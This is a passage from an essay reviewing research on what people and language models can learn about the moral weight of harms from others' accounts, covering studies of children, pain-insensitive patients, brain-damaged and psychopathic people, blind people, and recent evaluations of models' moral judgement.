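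The evidence that words have a larger effect than feelings is weaker than it looks. The study found an effect for the word "disgusting" and no clear effect for the smell, but this doesn't show that the word's effect was larger. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 0.8 to 4.5 for the smell and from 1.2 to 7.0 for the word, so they overlap between 1.2 and 4.5. Fewer than half the children in the smelly room rated the smell above the middle of the scale, although those who minded it most were no more inclined to condemn.

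The groups also differed in another way, since the words were about the aliens' behaviour, while the smell came from a bin. Rottman and colleagues note this, and suggest that an emotion has to be about an action to affect how people judge it. Hutton would agree, since Fred's horror was about slavery, not his surroundings. The words may also have worked partly by making the children feel something. Rottman and colleagues cite an experiment by Muris and others in which hearing that an unfamiliar animal was disgusting increased children's disgust towards it. So the study counts against the idea that any unpleasant feeling teaches morality, but few sentimentalists believe this.

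In a second experiment, another 30 seven-year-olds heard reasons, for example that filling the forest with cotton balls really hurts others. On average, they called seven of the 12 actions wrong, compared with about four and a half for the children who had heard emotional words. Some of the reasons made little sense, such as that the aliens hurt others by painting their own faces white, but these persuaded the children just as well as the sensible ones.

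About three months later, 28 of the children came back, and an adult they hadn't met showed them the pictures without comment. They condemned fewer actions than the first time, but their odds of calling an action wrong were still 2.4 times those of the children who had never heard testimony. Rottman and colleagues advise caution about this figure because it compares two separate samples. The new adult makes it less likely, though, that the children were just saying what the person in front of them wanted to hear.

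On the first visit, most of the children could give the reason they had heard. By the second, they still held the verdict, but their explanations no longer matched that reason and looked much like those of children who had never heard one. In Hills's terms, they had a moral belief without understanding. Most of them had probably forgotten where the belief came from.

The children hadn't gained knowledge either, since the reasons were invented. The experiment shows that children easily accept moral verdicts from adults, which pessimists about moral testimony don't deny. But the children's indifference to whether a reason made sense does give pessimists grounds for concern. The aliens' world was strange enough that painting one's face might have hurt somebody there, and the experiment doesn't show that children would be as easily led if the reasons were about people they knew, or that adults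 would be.

### Weight

The officer who knew Nadia's comparison with the lost promotion could judge how serious the jokes were without feeling what she felt. Two sets of experiments bear on whether people in general can do this, and their results at first seem to conflict.

In *What Constitutes Torture?* (2011), Loran Nordgren, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and George Loewenstein asked people to judge interrogation methods. In each of four experiments, some participants were feeling a mild version of the pain in question. In one, some people judged the use of cold while holding an arm in ice water, and others while holding an arm in room-temperature water. Those in pain were more likely to call a method torture or unethical.

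The researchers argue from their fourth experiment that comfortable people underestimate how much such methods hurt, and that the participants in discomfort did not exaggerate. This matters because the officials who decide what counts as torture usually work in comfortable conditions.

The ice-water experiment supports Helen, who told Joan that she had no idea, less than it first seems to. A third group put an arm in the water, then waited ten minutes before answering, and they judged the cold much as people did who hadn't felt it at all. If feeling the cold had taught them how bad it is, they should still have known ten minutes later. The pain seems to have helped them judge the cold only while they felt it. On this evidence, a person who suffered a harm last year may be hardly better at judging how bad it is than someone who has read about it.

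She may even be worse placed. Rachel Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015) found in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* that people who had endured something distressing, such as bullying, judged a person who failed to cope with it more harshly than people who had never been through it. They may have remembered that they coped but forgotten how hard it was. Lee's claim that people who clearly remember an experience can tell roughly how bad it was could still be true, but "clearly" would have to exclude memories like these. Memories of comparisons may last better. Helen can still remember that she thought the fraud was worse than the burglary, even when neither hurts any more.

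In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested whether people predict their own feelings better from another person's report than from information about the event. Twenty-five women students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Each made one prediction after seeing the man's photograph and profile, and another after seeing only how much a woman she didn't know had enjoyed meeting him. The average gap between predicted and actual enjoyment was about half as large when the women relied on the stranger's report. In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them, and another student's reaction was again a better guide than information about the evaluation. Most people expected such information to be more useful than another person's report.

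These findings are encouraging for testimony, because the stranger's report led to better predictions than the reader's imagination even though it was only a single rating with no reasons attached. A later paper by Gilbert and others is titled *Predicting What We Will Like: Asking a Stranger Can Be as Good as Asking a Friend* (2015).

The two sets of experiments are compatible. Nordgren's comfortable participants read about a method and had to imagine how much it would hurt. Nobody told them how former prisoners had rated the cold. They were like the women who had only a profile and a photograph, and they did badly, as Gilbert would predict. We would like to see an experiment with three groups. One would read about the method, one would read about it with an arm in ice water, and one would read how people who had undergone it compared it with other things they had suffered. If Gilbert's result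 carries over, the third group might do best.

Gilbert's finding may not carry over completely to moral testimony. A dull speed date is far less serious than torture, and the students were predicting their own feelings, whereas the seriousness of a wrong depends on more than how it feels. One student's reaction is also a good guide to another's only if the two tend to react alike, as students at the same university may. Nadia and Elena heard the same jokes and reacted very differently, so a third person with the same accent couldn't learn much by asking just one of them.

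People also expect such reports to be less useful than they are. A reader who has Helen's comparison may set it aside and imagine the fraud for herself. If she then misjudged the fraud's weight, it would be because she didn't use the testimony, not because words can't convey that weight.

### Rare harms

Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) compared description with experience in a different sense in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. A hundred students chose between gambles. In one problem, they could have 3 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4. Of the students who read these odds, 36 per cent chose the gamble. Other students didn't see the odds and had to learn what each option paid by pressing two buttons as often as they liked. Of these, 88 per cent chose the gamble.

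More generally, people who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they are, and people who sampled chose as if rare outcomes were less likely. One reason is that the samplers typically stopped after about 15 presses in all. Someone who presses a button seven times has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs one time in ten (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Dirk Wulff and colleagues (2018) reviewed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap*. They confirmed the gap and found that small samples were its largest cause, though some of it remained when sampling error was almost eliminated.

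"Experience" here means seeing numbers on a screen. Neither group suffered anything, so the gap between them doesn't prove that experiencing a harm teaches something words can't. Those who read the description also got exact odds, which moral testimony almost never includes. Helen doesn't say in her letter what proportion of old friends turn out to be frauds, and Joan might well overestimate it after reading such a vivid story. The gap is most relevant to motivation, since it concerns how strongly a known or suspected risk affects what people do, and it has no bearing on what a harm is like.

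One part of it probably does carry over. Most loans between friends get repaid, so someone who goes by her own experience will usually conclude that friends are safe to lend to and have no reason to look for exceptions. Helen would have learned more about Martin from a letter by either of the two earlier lenders than she had in the more than twenty years she had known him when she lent him the money.

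## What do people who lack the relevant feelings learn from others' accounts?

A warning about a shock reminds most people of pain they have felt, but people born unable to feel pain have no such memories. Others lose much of their guilt and empathy through brain damage, or seem never to have had much of either. All of these people have heard a lot about harm from others, so they are the closest real equivalents of the unfeeling Barney and of Mary before her burn.

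### People who have never felt pain

Someone with congenital insensitivity to pain can lean on a hot stove without noticing, but still grows up hearing people complain about burns and seeing them cry out. In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) gave three tasks to patients with this condition and to people who feel pain normally.

When the researchers described painful situations in words, the patients' ratings of the pain did not differ from the other group's. The patients were also about as likely to see pain in people's faces. But when the groups watched video clips of injuries in which nobody could be seen or heard reacting, the patients rated the pain significantly lower, their ratings varied more, and the clips upset them less.

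The ratings of described situations are good evidence that people can learn from others how bad a harm is. A patient who has never felt a broken ankle can still rate its pain roughly correctly, as the Martian could with human harms. If Kahane is right that a first pain teaches people why pain is bad, these patients never learned this, but they still gave the usual ratings.

In a silent clip, the patient has to spot the injury himself as well as judge how much it hurts. A description such as "he shut his finger in the car door" identifies the injury for him, and he may have heard people groan at those words many times. Most viewers can probably imagine how the injury would feel in their own finger, but he has no such sensation to imagine. So he may know how painful an injury is when somebody names it, but underrate it when he only sees it. Joan could have the same trouble with Martin, since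 nobody will be in her kitchen to name what he is doing.

The study could have missed a real difference between the ratings of described pain, because the condition is so rare that researchers can't easily gather large groups. It also compares the patients' ratings with those of other viewers, not with the pain the people in the clips felt, and viewers who wince might be overrating that pain.

The patients' judgements of pain from faces and clips were strongly related to their emotional empathy. The other group showed no such relationship. Danziger and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily need a normal experience of pain to perceive it in others or empathise with them. Without that experience, though, they may greatly underestimate others' pain when there are few emotional cues, unless they are empathetic enough to make up for it.

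In 2009 Danziger published a follow-up that used brain scans. Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine* describes participants seeing pictures such as a finger caught in shears and a man's face screwed up in pain. The review *Walking a fine line* reports that two regions associated with the emotional side of pain responded in both groups. In the patients alone, higher empathy scores went with more activity in areas that people use to take another person's perspective. The British Psychological Society reports that Danziger and his colleagues suggested the patients were relying on the other person's emotions to compensate for a sensation they couldn't simulate.

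People with one copy of a particular gene variant, which thins out some of the nerve fibres that carry pain, show a milder version of the same split. They can tell descriptions of painful situations from harmless ones as well as anyone, but they give lower estimates of how much a given injury would hurt them. Those estimates may well be correct, since the injury probably would hurt them less. They are mistaken only if they assume it would hurt other people as little.

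### Brain damage in infancy and in adulthood

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Adults with damage to both sides of it often lose much of their empathy, embarrassment and guilt, but keep their intelligence and their knowledge of moral rules. They learned those rules over decades in which their emotions were normal. Someone whose damage dates from infancy has to learn the rules without normal emotions, so comparing the two groups might show whether people need emotion to acquire moral knowledge or only to use it.

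In 1999, neurologists in Iowa described two young adults with prefrontal damage from early childhood. A vehicle had run over the woman when she was 15 months old, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the man's brain when he was three months old. Both grew up in stable, middle-class homes with siblings who turned out well, and both scored normally on intelligence tests. But they lied, stole and assaulted people, and showed no guilt.

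The neurologists asked them about dilemmas such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life. Both reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment, which is typical of ten-year-olds. They also had few ideas about how to settle everyday conflicts, such as two people wanting to watch different television channels. Adults with later damage can usually answer questions like these in a laboratory, even if they manage their own lives badly.

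The neurologists based a possible explanation on a card game in which players chose cards from four packs. Two packs paid $100 a card but took back $1,250 in penalties over every ten cards, a net loss of $250. The other two paid only $50 a card but took back $250 over every ten, a net gain of $250. Healthy players come to prefer the packs that pay less per card, and they begin to sweat slightly before they pick from a losing pack. Neither patient did either, although both sweated normally at a sudden loud noise. The neurologists suggested that the damage had disrupted the system through which people learn from rewards and punishments. Ordinary moral instruction hadn't worked either, though both patients had received plenty of it at home and at school.

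This evidence comes from only two people, though it seems to strongly support the view that people need emotion to acquire moral knowledge. The neurologists later searched their registry for every patient whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged by the age of 62 months, and found seven. Five had the expected combination of poor social behaviour and fairly normal intelligence, one had wider cognitive problems, and one had no significant impairment. The last patient's injury may have been smaller or luckier, but the case is a reason not to say that such damage always prevents moral learning.

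*Arrested development* (Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues, 2014) reports the largest comparison. It studied eight people whose ventromedial area was damaged at age 16 or younger. According to *Egocentric, Thief and/or Murderer* (Ulu, 2014), the study compared this group with nine people who had suffered childhood damage elsewhere in the brain, and with earlier results from six people with adult damage to the ventromedial area and 12 healthy people. The contrast between early and late ventromedial damage therefore depends on 14 of the 35 people.

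Participants read 50 scenarios and said whether they would do what was proposed in each. Some of the acts were simply selfish, such as lying on a tax return or harming an annoying boss. People with early brain damage agreed to these significantly more often than any other group. According to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* (2014), those injured before the age of five agreed most often, and those injured as adults rarely agreed, much like healthy people.

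The early group still seems to have learned that other people's welfare matters. They accepted acts such as lying to save others from physical harm about as often as anyone else did. The team thinks the group's difficulty is in weighing other people's welfare against their own interests.

The question also began "Would you", so the answers are evidence of people's motivation and only indirectly of their moral beliefs. A man who says he would lie on his tax return may know that it is wrong. The 1999 study asked whether acts were right or wrong, and why, so it is better evidence about knowledge, but it had far fewer participants.

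These cases also can't isolate the effect of emotion, because the patients had other impairments. The woman in the 1999 study did badly on a test of learning rules from feedback, and both patients struggled with a puzzle that requires planning. The case report *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* mentions a hypothesis about why early damage does so much harm. Distant parts of the brain may need to interact with this area to develop normally, so a small early injury could change a large network. If so, weak emotions may be only one of several reasons the patients failed to learn.

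Adults with later damage usually judge ordinary cases normally, but according to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, they are more willing than other people to kill someone with their own hands to save several others. They also tend to judge acts by what happened and neglect what the person meant to do. Suppose Martin had told Joan the story about the operation, but the bank had blocked her payment. Someone with this damage might think Martin had done little wrong, even if they could recite the rule against fraud.

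All this makes it likely that emotion helps people acquire moral knowledge, and that they can keep most of that knowledge after losing much of the emotion. It doesn't show that emotion is indispensable. Because there are so few early cases and the injuries affect more than feeling, researchers could easily have missed a patient who learned morality in some other way.

### Psychopathic offenders

People with psychopathy have shallow emotions and little empathy or remorse, and many repeatedly break the law. They have heard moral judgments all their lives, often about themselves. Philosophers and lawyers care whether people with psychopathy have understood these judgments, because an offender who can't tell right from wrong might not be responsible for what he does.

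In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a small sample of psychopathic offenders a task first used with children. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that the task asks whether an act would be acceptable if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but that hitting and pulling hair would still be wrong. The offenders had trouble separating moral wrongs from breaches of convention in this way. A popular explanation is that they don't empathise with victims, so they fail to see suffering as a reason that holds whatever the authorities say.

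Blair's offenders tended to say that hitting and talking in class were both unacceptable, even if the teacher allowed them. This mistake is surprising, because someone indifferent to suffering should treat hitting like talking in class and accept both with the teacher's permission. The offenders may have been unable to tell the two apart and condemned both to be safe. Or they may have wanted to sound reformed, as men in custody often have reason to.

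Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to limit such tactics with a forced-choice version of the task. Participants had to pick out which acts were moral wrongs, so they gained nothing by condemning everything. The study tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy, along with healthy people outside prison. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) report that this time the prisoners' total psychopathy scores were unrelated to how well they did. The new format probably accounts for much of the change, though the larger sample may also have contributed.

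If the later result is right, people with little empathy can learn which acts are wrong, and that some of them would be wrong even if they were permitted. They would then be learning part of the grounds for the verdict as well as the verdict itself. However, a total psychopathy score combines coldness with things like a long criminal record, so a prisoner with a high score may still have a fair amount of feeling. The result would be stronger evidence if it held for the coldest prisoners in particular.

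A prisoner can also sort the acts correctly by remembering what other people condemn, even if he doesn't condemn them himself. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study of Americans with different levels of psychopathy. Some participants said whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others said whether society would. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in what they think society accepts and in their own standards. Some of them may therefore have learned society's verdicts less accurately, and some may know those verdicts but not share them.

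Age may also matter. A researcher writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) says that juvenile offenders with psychopathic traits show a wider range of abnormal moral reasoning than adults with such traits. Adults may have caught up, or they may just have become better at saying what people want to hear. We would expect them to catch up if they had kept learning about morality from other people despite lacking the usual feelings. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart only by following the same offenders for years.

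The type of harm could also matter. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the usual dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without responding to anyone's distress. When the researchers asked members of the public separately about causing physical harm and causing emotional distress, they did find that psychopathy affected people's judgements. This fits the idea that talk teaches some things better than others. Children are told that hitting is wrong, but people say much less about how bad it is to frighten someone, and a person who doesn't respond to others' fear may have to learn this from the little they hear.

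Young and colleagues describe a puzzling gap between normal moral knowledge and abnormally immoral behaviour. The gap is less puzzling if people can reach a moral verdict without being motivated to act on it, as Joan might. Taber-Thomas and colleagues also re-examined earlier data on psychopathic criminals, who were more likely than other criminals to say they would do the selfish acts. People with early brain damage showed the same tendency. So psychopathy seems to affect what people say they would do more than whether they can tell which acts are wrong.

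### What blind people know about colour

It is hard to say how much a psychopathic man has learned about wrongness, partly because philosophers disagree about what there is to know. Colour is a simpler case, because everyone agrees that bananas are yellow, and someone blind from birth can't have found this out by looking. The cognitive scientist Marina Bedny and her colleagues have done much of the research on what blind people know about how things look.

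Blind people learn a lot about colour from what others say. Many know that red is closer to orange than to green, according to *Consensus Paper*, a survey of research on abstract concepts. In a study by Connolly and others, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, though a few could not. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that blind people also associate red with being heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. They must acquire at least part of that association without seeing either colour.

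Blind people also work out colours for themselves. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports that they agree with sighted people more about the colours of natural things, such as bananas, and of objects whose colour has a purpose, such as stop signs, than about objects whose colour has none. This makes sense if they understand why things have the colours they do. Someone who knows that a stop sign has to catch a driver's eye can infer that stop signs will look alike and that mugs won't, without hearing about any particular mugs. Hills's Eleanor would make a similar inference if she reasoned from meat to eggs.

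Blind people do lack some knowledge of how things look, though. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Kim and colleagues, from Bedny's group, of what blind and sighted people know about animals' appearance. Both groups said elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants said bears are larger than cows. The blind participants in Connolly's study didn't use colour to group fruits and vegetables, even though most of them knew the colours.

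Both gaps could have moral counterparts. People often mention that elephants are big but rarely compare the sizes of bears and cows. Similarly, they often say that murder is terrible but rarely say whether reading a friend's diary is worse than missing her wedding. A reader without the relevant feelings might therefore know which acts fall at the extremes of a moral scale but be unsure how to rank those in the middle, unless somebody like Helen happens to compare them. The reader might also know that a harm is serious without thinking of it when it matters, much as Connolly's participants knew that a lemon is yellow and still didn't put it with the bananas.

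The comparison makes moral testimony look better than it is in one respect. People agree that bananas are yellow, so blind people hear the same thing from everyone. But people who have had the same treatment may disagree about it, as Nadia and Elena did. A reader who has only their accounts can't settle the disagreement the way a sighted friend can settle what colour a shirt is.

### Other feelings to go on

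All of these people have some relevant experience. Those who can't feel pain can still be frightened, lonely or bereaved, and can know from experience what it is like to want something to stop. *Pain suffering and the self* notes that they feel distress when they see pictures of injured bodies. If a patient learns that a burn is worse than a week of grief, he understands this partly because he has grieved. Patients' good ratings of described injuries may therefore show that words let people extend feelings they already have. The link between patients' empathy and their judgements of pain also suggests this.

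The two young adults in the 1999 study had feelings too. The man had brief, explosive fits of anger, and the woman's moods changed quickly and often didn't suit the situation. Psychopathic offenders can be hurt, and many presumably resent being cheated. A man who hates being cheated knows something about what Martin did to Helen, even if he doesn't care about her. Similarly, blind people know from sound and touch what it is for one quality to be closer to a second than to a third, and can use this to make sense of what they hear about red and orange.

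These studies show what people who lack one kind of experience can learn from words when they have other experiences to build on. They are much weaker evidence about what a reader with no feelings, as a language model may be, could learn. The obvious test would be to study a person who had never minded anything, but doctors have not described anyone like that, and a baby who didn't mind hunger or cold would be unlikely to survive to reading age.

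## How much of what people write about harm and trust do language models pick up?

A language model is an AI system trained mainly to predict text, and it may be the closest thing to a reader who has never cared about anything. It has never burned a hand or lent money to a friend, but its training text includes more accounts of pain, fraud and betrayal than anyone could read in a lifetime. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3, an early model from the company OpenAI.

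### Learning from text and from feedback

A language model consists largely of billions of adjustable numbers. In training, a program gives it the start of a passage, such as "He had told the same story to two other people, who never saw their money", and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The program then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually followed, "again". It repeats this with an enormous amount of text. Nobody has to tell the model that fraud is wrong, but it will predict what people write after "What he did to me was" more accurately if its numbers reflect how people judge such acts.

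Developers usually add a stage of training that uses people's reactions. Xu and colleagues describe two methods that OpenAI used for GPT-3.5. In supervised learning, people supply correct answers and the model learns to produce them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer.

Language models are also trained on people's feedback, so it is misleading to say that they learn from description alone. Suppose a rater who once lost her savings to a friend compares two replies to someone in the same position. One explains how to contact the bank. The other also mentions how hard it is to lose the friend, and she prefers it because she remembers how hard that was. Her feeling affects the model's training even though she never describes it to the model. People blind from birth get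 similar help when sighted friends correct them about colours.

Xu and colleagues accept that feedback from raters may give models knowledge that people didn't get from language. They think this makes little difference to their results, because training on feedback penalises a model for moving far from what it learned from text. They also admit that outsiders can't measure the effect, because the companies keep the details private. A small shift could still matter if it mostly affects questions that raters feel strongly about.

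### Words for feelings and words for the body

Xu and colleagues asked four models to rate several thousand English words and compared the ratings with those of more than 4,000 people. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were tested in May and June 2023, and Google's PaLM and an early Gemini. Some scales measured feeling, such as how good or bad a word's meaning is and how exciting or calming it is. Others measured how strongly people experience a thing through each sense or by moving parts of the body.

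GPT-4's ratings of how good or bad words are had a correlation of 0.93 with people's, where 1 means that both put the words in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. GPT-3.5, which had no training on images, scored 0.90. Both models scored only 0.64 on how exciting words are, but two separate sets of human ratings also had a correlation of only 0.62 with each other.

The models did worse on the senses than on feeling and other general qualities, such as size, and they did worst on movement. The researchers tested whether a model's ratings agreed with a person's as closely as two people's ratings agreed with each other. In 16 of the 28 comparisons for feeling and other general qualities, they found no sign that the model did worse. The same was true of only 4 of the 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of the 20 for movement, and all six involved GPT-4, which had also learned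 from images. GPT-4 came close to matching people on sensations inside the body, which include pain and nausea, but the other three models did not come close.

One explanation is that models learn best what people write down. People often write that things are good or bad, but they rarely mention which muscles they used. Xu and colleagues suggest this explanation for movement, though they also think that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. If the first explanation is right, people could supply some of the missing information without giving the model a body. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* mentions a study by Wu and others that fits this, in which further training on some of people's sensory and movement ratings seemed to improve models' own ratings considerably.

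In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on Xu's study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how much information about sensory experience language already contains. If it contains a lot, a model trained only on text can learn more about that experience than the phrase "text only" suggests.

These ratings fall far short of moral judgement. A model can rate "betrayal" as very bad without being able to recognise a betrayal. The models were also predicting people's ratings, much as Feigl's Martian predicts what humans will do at a ceremony. When the researchers asked how strongly the models experienced things through the senses, they kept getting the reply that a model has no body, so they asked how strongly humans experience those things instead.

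### Spotting moral content

Tests on whole passages are closer to moral testimony. In 2025, Landowska and Skórski found that language models ranked among the top quarter of human annotators at detecting moral content in text, and missed less of it than the annotators did. Some of this advantage may arise because people start to skip things after labelling hundreds of passages. But the result suggests that a model can detect when a writer is talking about right and wrong.

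This ability could come from text or from feedback. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, studied three small models from the research institute Ai2 that had received no feedback training. He used six moral categories from psychology, including harm, cheating and betrayal. Each category had 40 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, matched for length and topic. For each category he trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish the moral sentences from the neutral ones using the model's internal activity.

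Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's internal activity. If that activity reflected only whether a sentence was about morality, all six directions would be the same and the cosine similarity between them would be 1. It would be about 0 if the six categories had nothing in common. In the main model, the average was 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees. For a comparable set of non-moral topics, it was 0.013, which is almost a right angle. The model's activity therefore distinguishes moral categories such as betrayal and harm, but also reflects something the categories share.

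Because these models had learned only by predicting text, feedback can't explain the result. Reblitz-Richardson points out that the shared part might be general emotional charge rather than morality. Each probe was trained on only 32 pairs, and another language model wrote most of the sentences. A probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it when it answers a question.

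### What comes to mind

People may know a fact and fail to think of it when it matters. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, looked for something similar in 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are much newer than the ones Xu tested. They gave each model 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations that each noun brought to mind. They sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, emotions and internal states, social matters, and mere verbal association.

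The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states. The researchers also checked whether models and people brought up each category for the same words. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, compared with an expected 0.97 or so between two groups of people. For emotions and internal states, the correlation was 0.26 for GPT-5.4, 0.21 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.16 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Larger models did no better than small ones.

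The same models did far better when asked about a category by name. Asked how strongly they related 751 nouns to things like emotion, morality and colour, the best model reached an average correlation of 0.76. Chlapanis and colleagues report 0.89 for people in their main text but 0.78 in an appendix, so the remaining gap could be moderate or almost nothing. They conclude that models can recover these aspects of meaning when asked, but don't bring them up as people do.

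The gap in the listing task may be smaller than it looks. The people answered in German and the models in English, although a second experiment with different words gave a similar result. More importantly, the models didn't do very well on concrete words either. Their best score on those words was 0.53, compared with more than 0.9 for people. Part of the gap may therefore come from a general difference in how models make lists. Feedback might cause some of that difference by teaching a model to give helpful, dictionary-like answers.

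If the pattern extends to moral cases, a model could agree that deceiving a friend is seriously wrong and still overlook the deception in a long story that doesn't describe it as wrong.

### Finding what matters in a story

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can both pick out the morally relevant facts of a case and reach a sensible verdict. They tested six models, namely OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3.

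In the first experiment, the models completed five tasks for each of 12 short moral cases from published collections: list the relevant features, divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each mattered, reach an overall judgement, and identify what further information would help. Twenty-two members of the public did the same tasks for some of the cases, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each case. Another 590 people compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each task.

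No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any task, and several did better. GPT-4o did better on four of the five.

The second experiment used 12 new cases, based on an unpublished collection of stories. The researchers removed morally loaded language and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. For example, a case in the usual style might read, "Martin lied about his daughter's operation to get £9,000 from an old friend." The word "lied" almost settles the moral question, and there are no irrelevant details to sort through. A case in the new style might mention that Martin wore a grey coat, that he asked after Helen's mother, that the café was closing early for the football, that he accepted £9,000 for an operation, and that the hospital had no record of his daughter. The reader has to work out which of these facts matter.

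Three models now did significantly worse than members of the public at identifying what mattered. The study reports scores on a logarithmic scale, where a model with a score of β is expected to win a fraction 1/(1 + e^−β) of comparisons against the human answer. Winning 50 per cent would mean that judges had no preference.

| Model | Wins on published cases | Wins on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
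| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal. The change is real but limited. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have won about two in five comparisons against the best of several human answers, and half the models did about as well as people. The models also matched people at giving reasons and reaching conclusions about the new cases. They mainly had trouble with noticing, as do Barney and the men who miss sexism.

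The human comparison group also changed between the experiments. If the 22 new people who answered the new cases wrote better answers than the earlier group, the models would look worse without having changed. The researchers also recruited professional moral philosophers, whose answers did no better than the public's. Perhaps philosophers are no better at this, or perhaps the judges, who were members of the public, didn't value what the philosophers added. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because the researchers had used it to rewrite the stories, though o1 and Llama 3.3 did no worse than people either.

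All six models are several generations old, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The experiment is more useful as a warning about tests, because the same models looked better or worse than people depending on how the cases were written.

### Remembered answers and helpful wording

The published cases may have been easier because they were already in the models' training text. Test collections are often freely available online, so developers can end up training models on them, sometimes with the answers included. A model could then do well on a case about theft because it was trained on that same case. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral abilities of language models, and 66 of them used fixed sets of cases. The risk therefore affects nearly the whole field, and it grows as developers train new models on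 more text.

Memorization can't fully explain the models' performance, though. In Kilov's second experiment, they gave reasons and conclusions about as good as people's for stories they had presumably never seen.

The wording of a test case can also reveal the answer. Kilov and colleagues point out that writers of these cases leave out irrelevant details, use verbs like "steal" and "save", and end with a question that makes clear that the case involves a moral choice. Readers also assume that a writer mentions only what is relevant. A model that has picked up this assumption from text may do badly on padded stories because it makes the understandable mistake of treating irrelevant details, such as a grey coat, as significant.

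Other evidence suggests that wording affects models' verdicts too much. Kilov and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which Albrecht and others reversed models' verdicts by rephrasing cases without changing their moral content. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added a single emotion to thousands of everyday situations. For example, a person buys a pedigree puppy instead of adopting one, "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated how acceptable each act was on a seven-point scale. Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. Ratings from Qwen-3-8B, a small model, shifted most, rising by 1.21 points on average with a positive emotion and falling by 1.15 with a negative one. Ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, the newest models in the study, shifted much less.

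Another set of cases paired reasonable claims with unreasonable ones, such as expecting dinner from a boyfriend because it is your anniversary and expecting it because you cheated on him. Adding emotions to the cases led some models to rate the unreasonable claims higher in up to 20 per cent of cases. People who judged some of the altered cases showed no such systematic shift.

Saim and Jiang treat the emotion as irrelevant to whether the act is right, but sometimes it is relevant. In some of their versions, a person acts "out of" anger or compassion, and a motive can make a moral difference. They call it a paradox that remorse raised the ratings, but people often think better of someone who is sorry. Still, joy doesn't seem like a reason to rate buying a particular puppy as more acceptable.

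Kilov's experiments can't show which explanation is right, because the new cases were unfamiliar, neutrally worded and full of irrelevant details all at once. A better design would change one of these at a time. Researchers could write each new case in loaded and neutral language, with and without those details. If the models did well on the new cases in loaded language, memory would not be the main reason they succeeded with the published ones.

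Whether helpful wording spoils a test also depends on what the test is for. Helen's letter says outright that Martin wronged her, and people who ask a model for advice will often use loaded language too. A model that relies on such words could understand most of what Helen wrote. It would help Joan less if she showed it Martin's own messages, which don't contain the word "fraud".

### Reasons and consistency

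Hills's test for understanding requires a person to explain a verdict and to apply the reason to new cases. Many studies of models test neither. Snoswell and colleagues found that models had to give verdicts in 68 of the 69 papers but reasons in only 33. Twenty-eight papers checked whether a model's verdicts were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions, and three tested whether a model can recognize when it needs more information. The researchers judged that only one paper gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find what mattered.

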